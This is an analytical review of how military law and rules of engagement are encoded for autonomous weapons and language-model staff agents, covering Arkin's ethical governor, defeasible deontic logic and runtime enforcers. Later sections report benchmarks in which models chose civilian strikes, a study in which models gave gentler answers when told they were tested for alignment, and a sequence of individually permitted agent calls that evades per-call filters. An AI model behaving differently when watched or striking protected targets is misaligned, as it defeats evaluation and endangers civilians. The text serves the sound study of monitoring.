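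If NBC was right, the cemetery ban was a policy that a commander could change. The prototype encodes it as a law of war, but the actual law is narrower. Article 53 of Additional Protocol I prohibits acts of hostility directed against historic monuments, works of art and places of worship that form the cultural or spiritual heritage of peoples. An ordinary cemetery may not qualify. Even when a site does, the treaty gives no immunity to soldiers standing near it. The encoded rule protects anyone who counts as "near" a landmark, even if the enemy is using the landmark as a firing position. An enemy who learned of the rule could therefore avoid attack by staying close to monuments.

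A force may well want that much caution, but it should then store the rule as an order with a stated distance, so that a commander who relaxes it for one mission does not appear to be relaxing the law. The misfiling also shows a limit to Arkin's point about explicit rules. The legal text on cultural property is fairly explicit, but the programmers still had to decide what counts as a landmark and what distance counts as close.

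A lawyer might also have stopped this attack because funerals draw families, but none of the assertions given for the scenario concerns civilian mourners. If the same gathering had taken place in a field far from any landmark, this prohibition would not have applied.

### A convoy beside a hospital

In the second scenario, the algorithm gets further. The drone finds an enemy convoy with a hospital nearby to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a stationary taxi to the south. No prohibition applies at first, and the order to engage convoys creates the obligation to attack. The convoy's military necessity is rated 2, which permits no more than low collateral damage.

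The drone carries missiles and 500-pound bombs, and the search selects a bomb. One release position would put the hospital inside the circle of structural damage, so the governor rejects it as a violation of the law. It also rules out positions that would damage the apartment building, because a target at this level does not justify so much harm. It then finds a position that spares both buildings and still hits the convoy, but the taxi remains inside the area where civilians may die. No available position avoids civilian casualties entirely, so the governor counts the expected harm as low and permits the strike.

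That result is not obviously unlawful, and a commander might defend it as proportionate. But the governor permitted the bomb because of one row in a hypothetical table. If necessity level 2 had forbidden low damage, the governor would have rejected the bomb and tried the missiles, which have a much smaller blast and might have spared the taxi. With the simulation's parameters, the missiles were also far less likely to stop the convoy, so a lawyer could dispute whether they were a feasible alternative. The algorithm did not address that question because the bomb had already passed.

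The result also depends heavily on the word "low", which the table does not define as a number of people. Arkin and colleagues call the same necessity level "relatively low" when they introduce the scenarios and "moderate" when they explain the result. The search covers weapons, targeting patterns and positions but not time, so the governor's options do not include waiting until the convoy has driven past the taxi, which a careful officer might suggest first.

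The hospital rule also works differently from the cemetery rule. It prohibits a strike only if the bomb would damage the hospital, so the convoy's position close to the building does not trigger it. The cemetery rule would follow the treaty more closely if it were written the same way, because it would protect the landmark rather than the ground around it. It is unclear whether the programmers intended the difference.

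### What two simulations can establish

The demonstrations show that the parts work together. A rule written as a formula can stop a simulated weapon, the search can move a strike away from a protected building, and the governor can identify the rule behind a refusal. In 2009, this was an advance on proposals that had not been implemented.

The two simulations show almost nothing about how often the governor would be wrong. Arkin and colleagues report no error rates, no comparison with human operators and no runs with false sensor data. They call accurate target discrimination "a major assumption" of the research, and Dennis and Fisher point out that the case studies supply the necessary information in advance as part of the scenario. In the design, the perception system attaches a certainty to each label and the governor compares it with a threshold (discussed in a later section), but the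 simulated drone identifies its targets correctly both times. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) raises the question of how anyone can ensure that a war robot classifies such situations correctly.

Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, surveyed the field a decade later and found no experimental evaluation of how well such robots handled difficult situations. He also judged that no known ethical governor could make the inference needed to tell whether a response is proportional. The governor does return a verdict on proportionality, but the part that requires judgement comes from the table.

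A useful test would run the governor on several hundred scenarios that military lawyers had judged independently, with realistic errors in the sensor labels. It would count both the unlawful strikes the governor allowed and the lawful ones it blocked. Using a controller that attacks every enemy in sight tests for the first kind of failure but reveals little about the second.

### Arkin's case for machines over soldiers

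Arkin never claimed that the prototype was ready for use. His final report to the Army, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (2009), says the project met all its goals, which were a survey and a proof of concept. A few years later, in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, he called the work "baby-steps" and said he did not have a solution ready for the field.

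In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin argues for continuing the work because robots can behave better in battle than human soldiers, though he accepts that they will not behave perfectly. A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold fire when a target's identity is uncertain. It feels no anger or fear. It can have sensors that no soldier has and combine information from many sources faster than a person can. It can avoid the human habit of forcing new information to fit an existing belief, which may have contributed to the USS *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Robots serving alongside soldiers could also report violations, and their presence might deter some.

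For the human side of the comparison, Arkin cites a 2006 report by the US Army Surgeon General's office on soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10 per cent reported mistreating non-combatants, which the report defined as unnecessarily damaging property or hitting or kicking someone. Only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. 45 per cent of soldiers and 60 per cent of marines did not agree that they would report a colleague who had injured or killed an innocent non-combatant.

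These figures are good evidence that troops under stress break the rules, but much weaker evidence that a machine would kill fewer civilians. They mostly concern cruelty and indifference, which a robot without emotions would lack, but the robot's likely error is mistaking a farmer for a fighter. Whether fewer civilians would die depends on how many deaths come from each cause and how often the machine errs, and the simulations measured neither.

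Several of the advantages also have little to do with the governor. A remotely piloted drone already frees its operator from the need to shoot first in self-defence, and Arkin himself cites reports of abuses involving Predator and Reaper drones with a human directly in charge. The governor's narrower contribution is to apply the same rules every time and identify which one it applied, which is useful if the rules and facts are right.

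People may not accept soldiers as the ethical standard for robots. In the online survey from the project's first year, 66 per cent of respondents wanted higher ethical standards for a robot than for a soldier, and 56 per cent objected to an autonomous robot taking human life in open warfare or covert operations. The typical respondent was an American or western European man in his twenties or thirties who liked technology, so the results do not represent the public. If anything, that group would probably be lenient toward robots.

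Arkin was more cautious about policy than his reputation suggests. He thought an outright ban premature but supported a moratorium until the technology met international standards. He expected machines to outperform soldiers "not soon and not easily", and only in narrow situations in wars between states, not in counterinsurgency. That would exclude operations like the one in Afghanistan that the cemetery scenario resembles. The problems he listed as unsolved included translating international law into a form machines can use and telling combatants from civilians. The prototype needed solutions to both to work outside a simulator.

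The wider design also kept a way round the governor. Arkin told Communications of the ACM that if the robot refused to fire and the operator insisted, the system would explain the refusal and require two people to sign off. It would then send a message to military lawyers for review. His description did not confine this override to refusals based on rules of engagement, so it seems that two people could also overrule a prohibition taken from the law. (Arkin later worked on ethical readiness, which the section on approval and responsibility takes up.)

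### What researchers built on it

Much of the later work concerns unarmed robots. Shim and Arkin adapted the governor to monitor conversations between people with Parkinson's disease and their caregivers. As Dennis and Fisher describe it, the system turns cues such as raised voices into logical statements and intervenes with words or gestures. The basic architecture is the same, but a mistaken intervention causes only an awkward moment.

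Winfield and colleagues at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory built a "consequence engine", which simulates what will happen to the robot and to nearby people after each possible action. It can divert a robot from its task to intercept someone who is about to walk into danger, whereas Arkin's governor acts only on proposed attacks. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) added formal verification of the engine's decisions. Such verification is slow, and Nallur reports that checking four properties of a related system for unmanned aircraft took four days. The proof shows that the machine follows its ethical policy but not whether the policy is right, so it would not have revealed the misfiled cemetery rule.

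Three papers from 2026 extend the idea. *Moral Rebel Agents* describes agents that repair a plan during execution instead of vetoing it. *Mechanical Conscience* criticises governors for judging only single actions or short plans, and keeps a running total of a system's deviations. Arkin's algorithm keeps no such total, so it could permit ten strikes in a row, each with "low" damage, without considering the total number of deaths. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* combines learned risk estimates with symbolic rules for robot arms.

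Two of the newer designs make the rules easier to correct. In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026), the enforcer uses a separate model of the rules while the system runs, so developers can revise them easily. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (2026) keeps a component that blocks forbidden actions but adds an outside adviser, such as a person or an expert committee. When the system misbehaves, the adviser states what type of action it should have taken and why, and the system uses this to revise its rules. On a weapon, the adviser would have to find most of those mistakes in simulation, because a correction in the field would come after the strike.

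## How can rules with exceptions and conflicts be written as logic?

The ethical governor stopped an attack whenever any prohibition applied. That is enough for absolute bans, but many rules in the law of armed conflict have exceptions. For example, Articles 12 and 13 of Additional Protocol I protect civilian hospitals from attack. A hospital can lose this protection if someone uses it, outside its humanitarian function, for acts harmful to the enemy, such as firing mortars from the courtyard. Even then, it loses protection only after the attacker has given a warning, with a reasonable time limit where appropriate, and the warning has been ignored.

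### Where plain if-then rules fail

A rule and its exception can contradict each other when written in ordinary logic. Take the rules "if it is a hospital, it has protection" and "if it is a hospital and someone uses it for harmful acts, it has no protection". When someone fires mortars from a hospital's courtyard, both conditions are true, so the hospital both has protection and doesn't. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so "release the weapon" follows too.

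The programmer can avoid this by writing the exceptions into the first rule:

$$\text{hospital} \land \neg(\text{harmful} \land (\neg\text{due} \lor \text{unheeded})) \rightarrow \text{protected}$$

Here "due" means that the attacker owes a warning, and "unheeded" means that the hospital has ignored one. The formula is correct and a computer can evaluate it instantly. But it no longer resembles the treaty, so a lawyer has to work out what it means before approving it, and each new exception requires rewriting the whole condition. It also puts the burden of proof in the wrong place. The law protects a hospital until someone shows otherwise, but strict logic can't derive that protection if nobody knows whether fighters are using the hospital.

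### Duties, permissions and breaches

In deontic logic, O stands for obligation, F for prohibition and P for permission. A prohibition on attacking is the same as an obligation not to attack, so logicians often define F in terms of O. An act is weakly permitted if no rule forbids it, and strongly permitted if a rule expressly allows it. A strong permission can override a prohibition.

*A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2024) summarises the standard version of this logic, in which an act is obligatory if it happens in every ideal world. This definition causes problems once someone has broken a rule. For example, Article 57 requires attackers to suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target has special protection, as a hospital does. But nobody is attacking the hospital in any ideal world, so any statement that begins "if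 you are attacking it" is automatically true there. This applies to both "if you are attacking it, suspend the attack" and "if you are attacking it, carry on", so the definition makes both instructions obligatory.

In logic, a contrary-to-duty obligation is a duty that arises from the breach of another duty. Such obligations lead to one of several known paradoxes of normative reasoning. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) gives these paradoxes as the reason encoding law needs more sophisticated deontic logics.

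### Rules that other rules can defeat

Defeasible deontic logic was designed for this kind of legal reasoning. A theory in this logic consists of facts, rules and a priority relation that ranks some rules above others. Strict rules, written with →, have no exceptions, while defeasible rules, written with ⇒, hold unless a conflicting rule defeats them.

Some rules impose duties, and others define what counts as what. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, gives a traffic example in which drivers may not proceed at a red light but may turn right if it is safe. A person sees that the second rule is an exception to the first, but a program can connect the two only if it also has the rule "turning right counts as proceeding".

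To establish a conclusion by defeasible rules, a program takes three steps:

1. It finds a rule that supports the conclusion and whose conditions are all true.
2. It finds every rule for the opposite conclusion whose conditions are also true.
3. It accepts the conclusion if each of those opposing rules ranks below some applicable rule on the supporting side.

If neither side passes, the program establishes neither conclusion. The time this takes grows only in proportion to the size of the theory.

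Breaches have their own operator, ⊗, which lists duties in order. The rule

$$\text{protected} \Rightarrow_O \neg\text{attack} \otimes \text{suspend}$$

creates a duty not to attack. If the facts show that an attack is under way anyway, the duty to suspend it takes effect. Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, like this logic partly because a robot that breaks its first duty can still remain within the law by meeting the second. That reading would be wrong for a hospital, since suspending an unlawful strike does not excuse having started it. A military enforcer should therefore record the breach even when the system meets the fallback duty.

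### The hospital, worked through

The hospital rule needs five defeasible rules.

| Rule | In words | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | A hospital has protection | $\text{hospital} \Rightarrow \text{protected}$ |
| H2 | A hospital used for harmful acts has none | $\text{hospital}, \text{harmful} \Rightarrow \neg\text{protected}$ |
| H3 | It keeps its protection if a warning is due | $\text{hospital}, \text{harmful}, \text{due} \Rightarrow \text{protected}$ |
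| H4 | It loses its protection once a warning has gone unheeded | $\text{hospital}, \text{harmful}, \text{unheeded} \Rightarrow \neg\text{protected}$ |
| H5 | Nobody may attack a place that has protection | $\text{protected} \Rightarrow_O \neg\text{attack}$ |

Each exception outranks the rule it qualifies, so H2 > H1, H3 > H2 and H4 > H3.

Suppose that at dawn the hospital is only treating patients. At 10:00 a mortar crew starts firing from its courtyard. The attacker broadcasts a warning with a deadline of noon, and at 12:05 the crew is still firing.

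| Time | Facts | Rules on protection that apply | How the conflict ends | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dawn | hospital | H1 | No conflict | Protected, so H5 forbids an attack |
| 10:00 | hospital, harmful, due | H1, H2, H3 | H3 defeats H2 | Protected, so H5 forbids an attack |
| 12:05 | hospital, harmful, due, unheeded | H1, H2, H3, H4 | H4 defeats H3, and H2 defeats H1 | Not protected, so H5 does not apply |

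At 12:05 two rules still support protection, but a different opposing rule overrides each of them. If the crew leaves at 12:10, "harmful" becomes false, only H1 applies, and the hospital regains its protection, without anyone having to edit a rule at any point.

The last result does not make an attack lawful. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for legal controls on AI systems, restates the general requirement that each attack satisfy distinction, proportionality and precautions. The hospital is probably still full of patients, so an attack could be disproportionate. Adding a rule that strongly permits attacks on unprotected hospitals would be a mistake because, if it ranked too high, it would also override the ban on disproportionate attacks.

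The five rules also contain a flaw that is easy to miss. H3 applies only if someone has entered the fact "due". If nobody has, the hospital loses its protection with the first mortar round and without any warning. The treaty makes the warning the normal case, so the encoding should too. Another defeasible rule, $\text{harmful} \Rightarrow \text{due}$, fixes this, and a higher-ranking exception can cover any situation in which no warning is due. (Some lawyers hold that soldiers under fire from the building may shoot back at once.)

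"Unheeded" has a similar problem. If the crew leaves and another arrives a week later, the old entry would remove the hospital's protection before anyone had warned the newcomers. The programmers have to define "unheeded" so that it expires when the misuse stops, which temporal logic can express. They also have to decide what counts as "harmful". Article 13 excludes some things, such as light weapons staff carry for their own defence and wounded soldiers being treated there, but it gives no complete definition.

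### When an order conflicts with the law

Suppose it is 10:05 and the rules of engagement include an order to destroy every mortar in the area. The order creates a duty to attack the courtyard, but H5 forbids it.

Olson and colleagues list three common ways to settle such conflicts: prefer the more specific rule, the more recent one, or the one from the higher authority. Designers have to rank these three. Authority has to come first, so that no order can override a legal prohibition. If recency came first, an order issued this morning would override a treaty from 1977. Between two orders from the same headquarters, the later one should normally apply.

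Some conflicts disappear on a closer reading. Olson and colleagues point out that a duty to do something is not a duty to do it in every specific way. Someone who must cook on Monday need not help with the vegetables, because cooking anything satisfies the duty. A ban, however, covers every specific form of the act. By the same reasoning, an order to put a mortar out of action need not conflict with the ban on attacking the hospital, if troops can hit the mortar after it leaves. A programmer who writes the order as "attack each mortar on sight" creates a conflict that the commander may not have intended.

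Forgetting to rank two rules is more dangerous. If the order and H5 have no priority between them, each blocks the other, and the program establishes neither a duty to attack nor a duty not to attack. An enforcer that blocks only what it can prove is forbidden would then allow the strike. The designers can prevent this by making the enforcer hold fire whenever a conflict remains unresolved. Waldner and colleagues similarly require a robot arm to stop moving when two unranked rules conflict.

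### Three systems that connect the logic to a planner

Researchers have tested rules with exceptions on systems that plan and act. The three tests described here were civilian and involved a video game, a care robot and a simulated arm that pushes a cube. None included a weapon, a rule of humanitarian law or an opponent trying to exploit the rules.

Neufeld's 2022 work is the earliest of the three. It builds on a "normative supervisor" that she and colleagues published the year before. The supervisor translates the current situation and the rules into defeasible deontic logic and passes them to a theorem prover. The test was a small version of Pac-Man, in which the player earns extra points for eating ghosts. The rules required Pac-Man to be "benevolent" and stated that eating a person is not benevolent and that eating a blue ghost counts as eating a person. The prover had to derive from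 these rules that Pac-Man may not eat blue ghosts.

The supervisor could penalize violations during training, block them during play, or both. Each version trained for 9,000 games and then played 1,000 test games.

| Use of the rules | Games won | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.5% | 0.851 |
| Punishment in training | 82.0% | 0.142 |
| Blocking during play | 46.6% | 0 |
| Both | 86.3% | 0.001 |

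In the smaller maze, blocking alone enforced the rule perfectly but made Pac-Man play much worse, because it had learned a strategy that depended on eating ghosts. An armed force that puts an enforcer around a vendor's planner might see a similar drop in performance if the planner had never trained under the rules. In a larger maze with two ghosts, blocking alone failed about 43 times in 1,000 games. Neufeld attributes these failures to positions where Pac-Man was trapped between the two ghosts and had to eat one.

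An added rule permitting Pac-Man to eat blue ghosts overrode the ban as intended, and in the small maze the trained agent again ate them at the original rate. Rules for what to do after a breach worked less well. The prover allowed an agent only one action at a time, so a duty to do A implied a strict ban on B, even when B was the required fallback. The agent would receive the same punishment for the fallback as for doing something worse.

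*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* uses structured English instead of formal deontic logic. Its rules, called SLEEC rules, cover social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements. Each has the form "if A then do X, unless B, in which case do Y", with further "unless" clauses if needed. The hospital case fits this form well: if the planner proposes to attack a hospital, block the attack; unless the hospital is in harmful use, in which case warn and wait; unless the warning has gone unheeded, in which case move on to the proportionality check.

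A compiler turns the rules into an abstract state machine, a formal model that a computer can run step by step alongside the robot. With *C* for conditions and *X* for the required responses, a rule with two exceptions becomes

$$C_0 \land \neg C_1 \rightarrow X_0, \qquad C_0 \land C_1 \land \neg C_2 \rightarrow X_1, \qquad C_0 \land C_1 \land C_2 \rightarrow X_2$$

The researchers wrote nine rules for a robot that helps diabetic patients with meals and exercise. They ran 750 test cases with randomly chosen conditions, and the enforcer produced the expected response in all of them. The expected responses came from the same rules, so the results show that the program carries out the rules as written, but not whether the rules are good. The tests used a small wheeled robot in place of the care robot, with simulated sensor readings, and the team separately demonstrated one rule on a humanoid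 robot. The enforcer took 76 milliseconds on average and never more than 104. In further tests on artificial rule sets, the time to run the state machine grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses, which matters little for nine rules but could matter for several hundred.

Waldner and colleagues went furthest in connecting the logic to learned components. Their simulated robot arm pushed a cube across a grid of nine cells to the opposite side. The rules banned the cube from the centre cell unless a green sign permitted it to enter, and required it to leave if it entered without permission. The planner used a world model, a neural network that predicts what the camera will show after each possible push. Smaller networks called probes turned each prediction into facts such as the cube's position, and the planner discarded any push whose predicted result was illegal.

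Over 400 runs, the arm obeyed the law in 64.7 per cent, 5.9 times as often as an arm that ignored the rules. It reached its goal in 66.2 per cent, compared with nearly 100 per cent for the lawless arm. Most of the violations came from wrong predictions about where the cube would end up: a version that received the cube's true position obeyed in 93 per cent of runs. (The section on learned classifiers returns to this problem.)

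The exceptions and fallback duties mostly had the intended effect. When the arm had the chance to push the cube into the centre, it did so 7.4 per cent of the time under the ban and 53.5 per cent under a green sign. In a second experiment, the researchers added a rule during the run, which made the cube's position in the centre illegal in 152 cases. In 114 of these, the cube was out of the centre by the next step. The legal reasoning took 16.6 milliseconds per decision, while planning took 12.5 seconds per action.

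### Who translates the law, and who catches the mistakes?

Someone has to turn the treaty into rules like H1 to H5, but lawyers usually can't write the logic and engineers usually can't interpret the treaty. One answer is a programming language that resembles legal drafting. *Automating Defeasible Reasoning in Law* (2022) describes one called L4, in which keywords mark which rules override others. It also mentions Catala, which programmers have used extensively for tax law.

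People can misread a rule before they write it as a formula. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a benchmark of how language models make military decisions, summarises Article 57(2)(b) as a requirement that humans plan and decide an attack. The provision actually requires an attack to be cancelled or suspended if it turns out to be unlawful. An encoding based on the summary would check for a human planner and omit the duty to stop.

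Four specialists reviewed the care robot's rules one by one, and their comments led to new rules and several corrections. But all four were academics in computing-related fields who had published on SLEEC rules, and a nurse might have noticed other problems. The mealtime rule has three "unless" clauses, in this order: the patient is asleep, is in the dreaming stage of sleep, or is at risk of dangerously low blood sugar. Under the published formula, each exception counts only if all the earlier ones are true. The robot would therefore alert the nurse to the blood-sugar risk only if the patient were asleep and dreaming. If the patient were awake, it would remind them to eat instead. This ordering works for the hospital rule because a warning matters only after harmful use, but the danger of low blood sugar does not depend on sleep.

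Software can search for such gaps. Benzmüller and colleagues use model finders, programs that look for a situation in which a given set of statements is true. A reviewer could ask for a case in which nobody has warned the hospital and H5 does not apply, and the search would reveal the missing "due". The three facts besides "hospital" have only eight combinations, so a military lawyer could write down the right answer for each before seeing the program's. That would test the program better than comparing it with its own rules.

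Even a correct formula leaves a choice about how to measure its terms. Waldner and colleagues rescored the same runs under four readings of the ban on the centre cell. The ban could apply to the cube's midpoint or its whole area, and to its entire path or only its final position. The arm's compliance rate ranged from 65.5 to 97.8 per cent depending on the reading. "Attack a hospital" leaves a similar choice, since it could cover the building, its grounds or anything within the blast radius. Waldner and colleagues recommend that drafters supply the intended measurement with each rule, so that others can check the engineer's choice.

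Language models could do much of the drafting. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) compares how well models translate legal texts into the logic used here. In *Towards Neuro-symbolic Causal Rule Synthesis, Verification, and Evaluation*, Rehan, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) propose a fuller process for driving rules. A language model breaks a goal into conditions, merges duplicates and translates the results into logic. A separate program then checks the syntax, looks for contradictions with existing rules and tests whether the new rules preserve required safety properties. The published experiment covers only the drafting steps.

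Two of its sample translations contain errors that show why the checks are needed, but the checks may not catch them. For a car merging into heavy traffic, the model translated "driver maintains control of the vehicle" as a rule that the car will not collide if it has safe distances in front and behind and does not change lanes. But merging usually requires a lane change, and a car can skid out of control on an empty road. The model translated "sufficient distance from other vehicles to merge safely" as a rule that light traffic implies safe distances, which does not apply in heavy traffic. Both formulas are grammatical and don't contradict each other, so a syntax or consistency check could pass them.

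Rehan and colleagues used GPT-4o mini, a small model that newer ones have long outperformed, so the samples are weak evidence of what current models can do. Better models will make fewer mistakes of this kind, but the remaining mistakes may be harder to spot because the model also writes a fluent explanation of each formula. The researchers had also used ChatGPT to extend the list of legal and safety principles that guided the drafting, which in a military project would mean a language model had helped write the law it was translating.

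A safer use might be to have a model write a second translation without seeing the first, and have lawyers examine every set of facts for which the two give different results. This would expose mistakes made in only one translation, but not a misreading shared by both.

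## Can language-model staff agents be held to written military rules?

The enforcers described so far check machines that move, aim or fire. Armed forces are also bringing language models into staff work, which produces plans and orders. A staff agent is a program in which a language model reads reports and requests, then calls software tools to act on them. These tools might book an aircraft, amend a cargo list or send a medical record to an ally. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* describes Thunderforge, a US Defense Department programme meant to use such agents to draft operations plans and orders, starting with the American commands for Europe and the Indo-Pacific. A staff agent does not directly control weapons, but its tool calls can still break the law or an order. An enforcer can check each call before it takes effect.

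### What models choose when nothing stops them

*Red Lines and Grey Zones* mainly benchmarks how models choose targets when no enforcer restrains them. In each of its 90 runs, one model controls six fictional nations in a 14-turn air conflict. Each nation chooses up to three actions per turn from a menu of 30. Fifteen are strikes: five on military targets, five on dual-use infrastructure such as bridges and power plants, and five on civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps.

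| Model | Runs with at least one civilian strike | Civilian strikes per run | Dual-use strikes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 66.7% | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | About a third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 16.7% | 0.90 | 14.77 |

A run contains up to 252 choices, so even LLaMA-3.1 chose a civilian target only about 1.4 per cent of the time. With 30 runs per model, the strike counts are enough to distinguish LLaMA from Gemini, but not GPT-4o from either. The benchmark also assigns an assumed death toll to each civilian or dual-use strike, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area. The average assumed toll per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

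An enforcer could have prevented every one of these civilian strikes with a list of five forbidden menu items. The dual-use strikes are harder to prevent this way, because whether a power plant is a military objective depends on the circumstances. The models chose dual-use targets between 5 and 16 times as often as civilian ones.

The benchmark has no human players for comparison, the models it tested are old, and about half the options it offers are strikes, which may encourage models to choose them. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios drawn from real conflicts since 1945. The best closed models mostly kept to the law, while small models suited to portable hardware broke it at rates approaching 70 per cent. Performance also dropped sharply when the researchers compressed models to four bits per parameter, a common way to fit them on field computers.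 Asking a model to set out its reasoning first reduced violations.

But good test results may not carry over to real use. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. Adding a sentence that told the models they were being tested for alignment with human values lowered the average from 20.7 to 7.3. Ratings fell for all 20 models, mainly because they gave less weight to the chance of success and to domestic support. The weight they gave to civilian deaths did not clearly increase overall. The experiment concerned starting wars, so it doesn't show how models choose targets, but it gives armed forces a reason to check calls during operations as well as test models beforehand.

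### Four permitted steps to an unlawful flight

The most detailed design for such checks is in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026). Its main example is an agent that plans medical evacuations under a standing clause with three requirements. Aircraft flying under the protective medical marking may carry nothing outside their medical function. Staff may share a casualty's record only with approved medical facilities, and only with authority for that casualty. Urgent casualties must leave within the hour.

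Suppose the agent makes these four calls:

| Call | Why it passes on its own | What the enforcer records |
|---|---|---|
| Request the medical marking | An evacuation flight may carry it | The marking is in force |
| Plan a route across the front line | A protected flight may cross | The route leaves friendly airspace |
| Amend the cargo list | The cargo field still reads "cargo" | The free-text field mentions ammunition |
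| Cross the line | A protected flight may cross | All three facts now hold, so it refuses |

An aircraft carrying military supplies loses the protection its marking indicates, so flying it across the line under that marking is improper use of the emblem. It might also be perfidy, which is abusing an enemy's trust in protected status to kill, injure or capture. Perfidy depends on intent, which software cannot establish, so the enforcer blocks the crossing based only on observable facts.

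A filter that inspects each call separately would miss this violation. To catch it, a filter would have to keep a record of the marking, track the aircraft's location and interpret the free text. The refusal leaves the agent with lawful options, such as unloading the ammunition or giving up the marking and its protection.

The encoded rule is narrower than the clause it came from. The clause covers any aircraft flying under the marking, but the encoded rule applies only once the aircraft crosses the front line. A marked aircraft carrying ammunition between two bases in friendly territory would therefore violate the clause without triggering a refusal. Kekatos and colleagues took the encoded rule as correct in their tests, so the tests could not reveal this gap.

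### Splitting a clause into place, time and text

Kekatos and colleagues divide each clause into a spatial, a temporal and a textual part, and a separate monitor checks each one. All three monitors read the same event log, which records the caller, time, tool and details of each call.

The spatial monitor uses a map that contains both physical locations and computer networks. Distance between locations is measured in kilometres, and distance between computers is the number of boundaries a record would have to cross, such as the one between a medical network and a partner's general network. The same method can therefore check both where an aircraft may land and where a record may be sent.

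The monitor checks whether a permitted path leads from one point to another, which is more precise than checking the distance between them. In one example, landing zones must be at least 4 kilometres from a threat. The monitor rejects a zone with an open 3-kilometre path to the threat but accepts one 2.5 kilometres away because the terrain between them shields it. Similarly, a forbidden network endangers a casualty's record only if an open channel leads from the record to that network.

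The spatial part has its own monitor because the temporal logic used for the other rules cannot express "reachable through any number of links" in a single formula that works for networks of every size. Engineers could list every path through a small, known network, but the agent can open a new channel during the mission and make the list out of date.

**Time.** The temporal monitor uses past-time rules like the ten-minute authorisation in the section on runtime enforcers. The main rule for launching an evacuation flight is, in simplified form,

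$$\text{launch} \rightarrow \mathsf{once}_{\le 6\text{h}}\,\text{clearance} \;\land\; \mathsf{once}_{\le 6\text{h}}\,\text{authority} \;\land\; (\text{urgent} \rightarrow \mathsf{once}_{\le 1\text{h}}\,\text{report})$$

A launch therefore needs a clearance and a launch authority from the last six hours. If the casualty is urgent, the launch also needs a casualty report from the last hour. Each authority to share records covers only one casualty and one recipient.

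The last part of the formula sets a deadline, like the earlier duty to search within an hour, and an enforcer cannot make anyone meet a deadline by blocking actions. If the report is 61 minutes old, the enforcer stops the flight and the casualty waits even longer. A force would do better to raise an alarm when the deadline is missed and let the aircraft leave. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that their framework cannot express a duty such as getting the casualty to a surgeon, and that their time limits are adjustable settings rather than validated doctrine.

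The textual monitor identifies records that contain casualty details so that the other two monitors can apply the rules protecting those records. It also looks for problems that appear only in free text, such as a supposedly sanitised summary that still identifies the patient. In the prototype, it is a fixed list of cue words, so it will miss a cargo note that describes ammunition in words not on the list.

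A check that relies on cue words such as "ammunition" could also refuse lawful medical flights, because the word alone can't distinguish a wounded soldier's magazine from a crate of shells. Article 28 of Additional Protocol I allows a medical aircraft to carry small arms and ammunition taken from the wounded on board and not yet handed over, as well as light weapons for the medical staff's own defence.

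### Combining verdicts and trying the call on a copy

A list of cue words is much less reliable than a map or a clock, so the framework separates definite findings from presumptions. Each monitor returns one of four verdicts, ranked here from best to worst:

$$\text{satisfied} \prec \text{presumably satisfied} \prec \text{presumably violated} \prec \text{violated}$$

"Presumably" means the verdict relies on a guess, such as a match with a cue word. The combined verdict is the worst of the three. Under the default policy, the enforcer refuses definite violations and sends presumed ones to an operator, while the precautionary policy has it refuse both.

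If the spatial monitor reported a violation whenever an aircraft crossed the front line, taking the worst verdict would make the enforcer refuse every lawful medical evacuation across it. The designers therefore treat the crossing as a condition that switches the rule on, and the rule counts as satisfied until that condition is true. Adding such a condition can only remove refusals, but it can remove too many, as the flight between friendly bases shows.

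Before any call takes effect, the enforcer applies it to a copy of the world model, which holds the map, the open channels, the location of each record and the log of authorisations. It runs the monitors on the result, discards the changes, and carries out the real call only if the policy allows the combined verdict. This lets it stop a violation early. For example, it can refuse to open a channel that would put a casualty's record within reach of a forbidden network, before anyone tries to send the record.

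The copy contains only what the software has recorded. If a loading crew puts ammunition aboard without updating the cargo list, the trial run shows a lawful flight. Each refusal does identify the rule and the monitors behind it, which gives an officer something specific to check. (Who answers for accepting an agent's recommendation is a question for a later section.)

### What the simulations measured

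Kekatos and colleagues began with 18 hand-written sequences of calls for the evacuation agent. Nine led to a violation and nine were legitimate.

| What checked the calls | Violating sequences that succeeded | Legitimate sequences refused |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 0% |
| Any one monitor | 78% | 0% |
| The best pair (place and text) | 33% | 0% |
| All three, default policy | 11% | 0% |
| All three, precautionary policy | 0% | 0% |
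| A filter with no memory of earlier calls | 67% | 33% |

The 11 per cent is a single sequence, which the default policy referred to an operator. The filter without memory did badly on both types of error, because it could not tell whether anyone had authorised a release. These results support using all three monitors, but the researchers designed the sequences around their own rules. Nine sequences are also too few to establish a rate, since zero failures in nine sequences is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 30 per cent.

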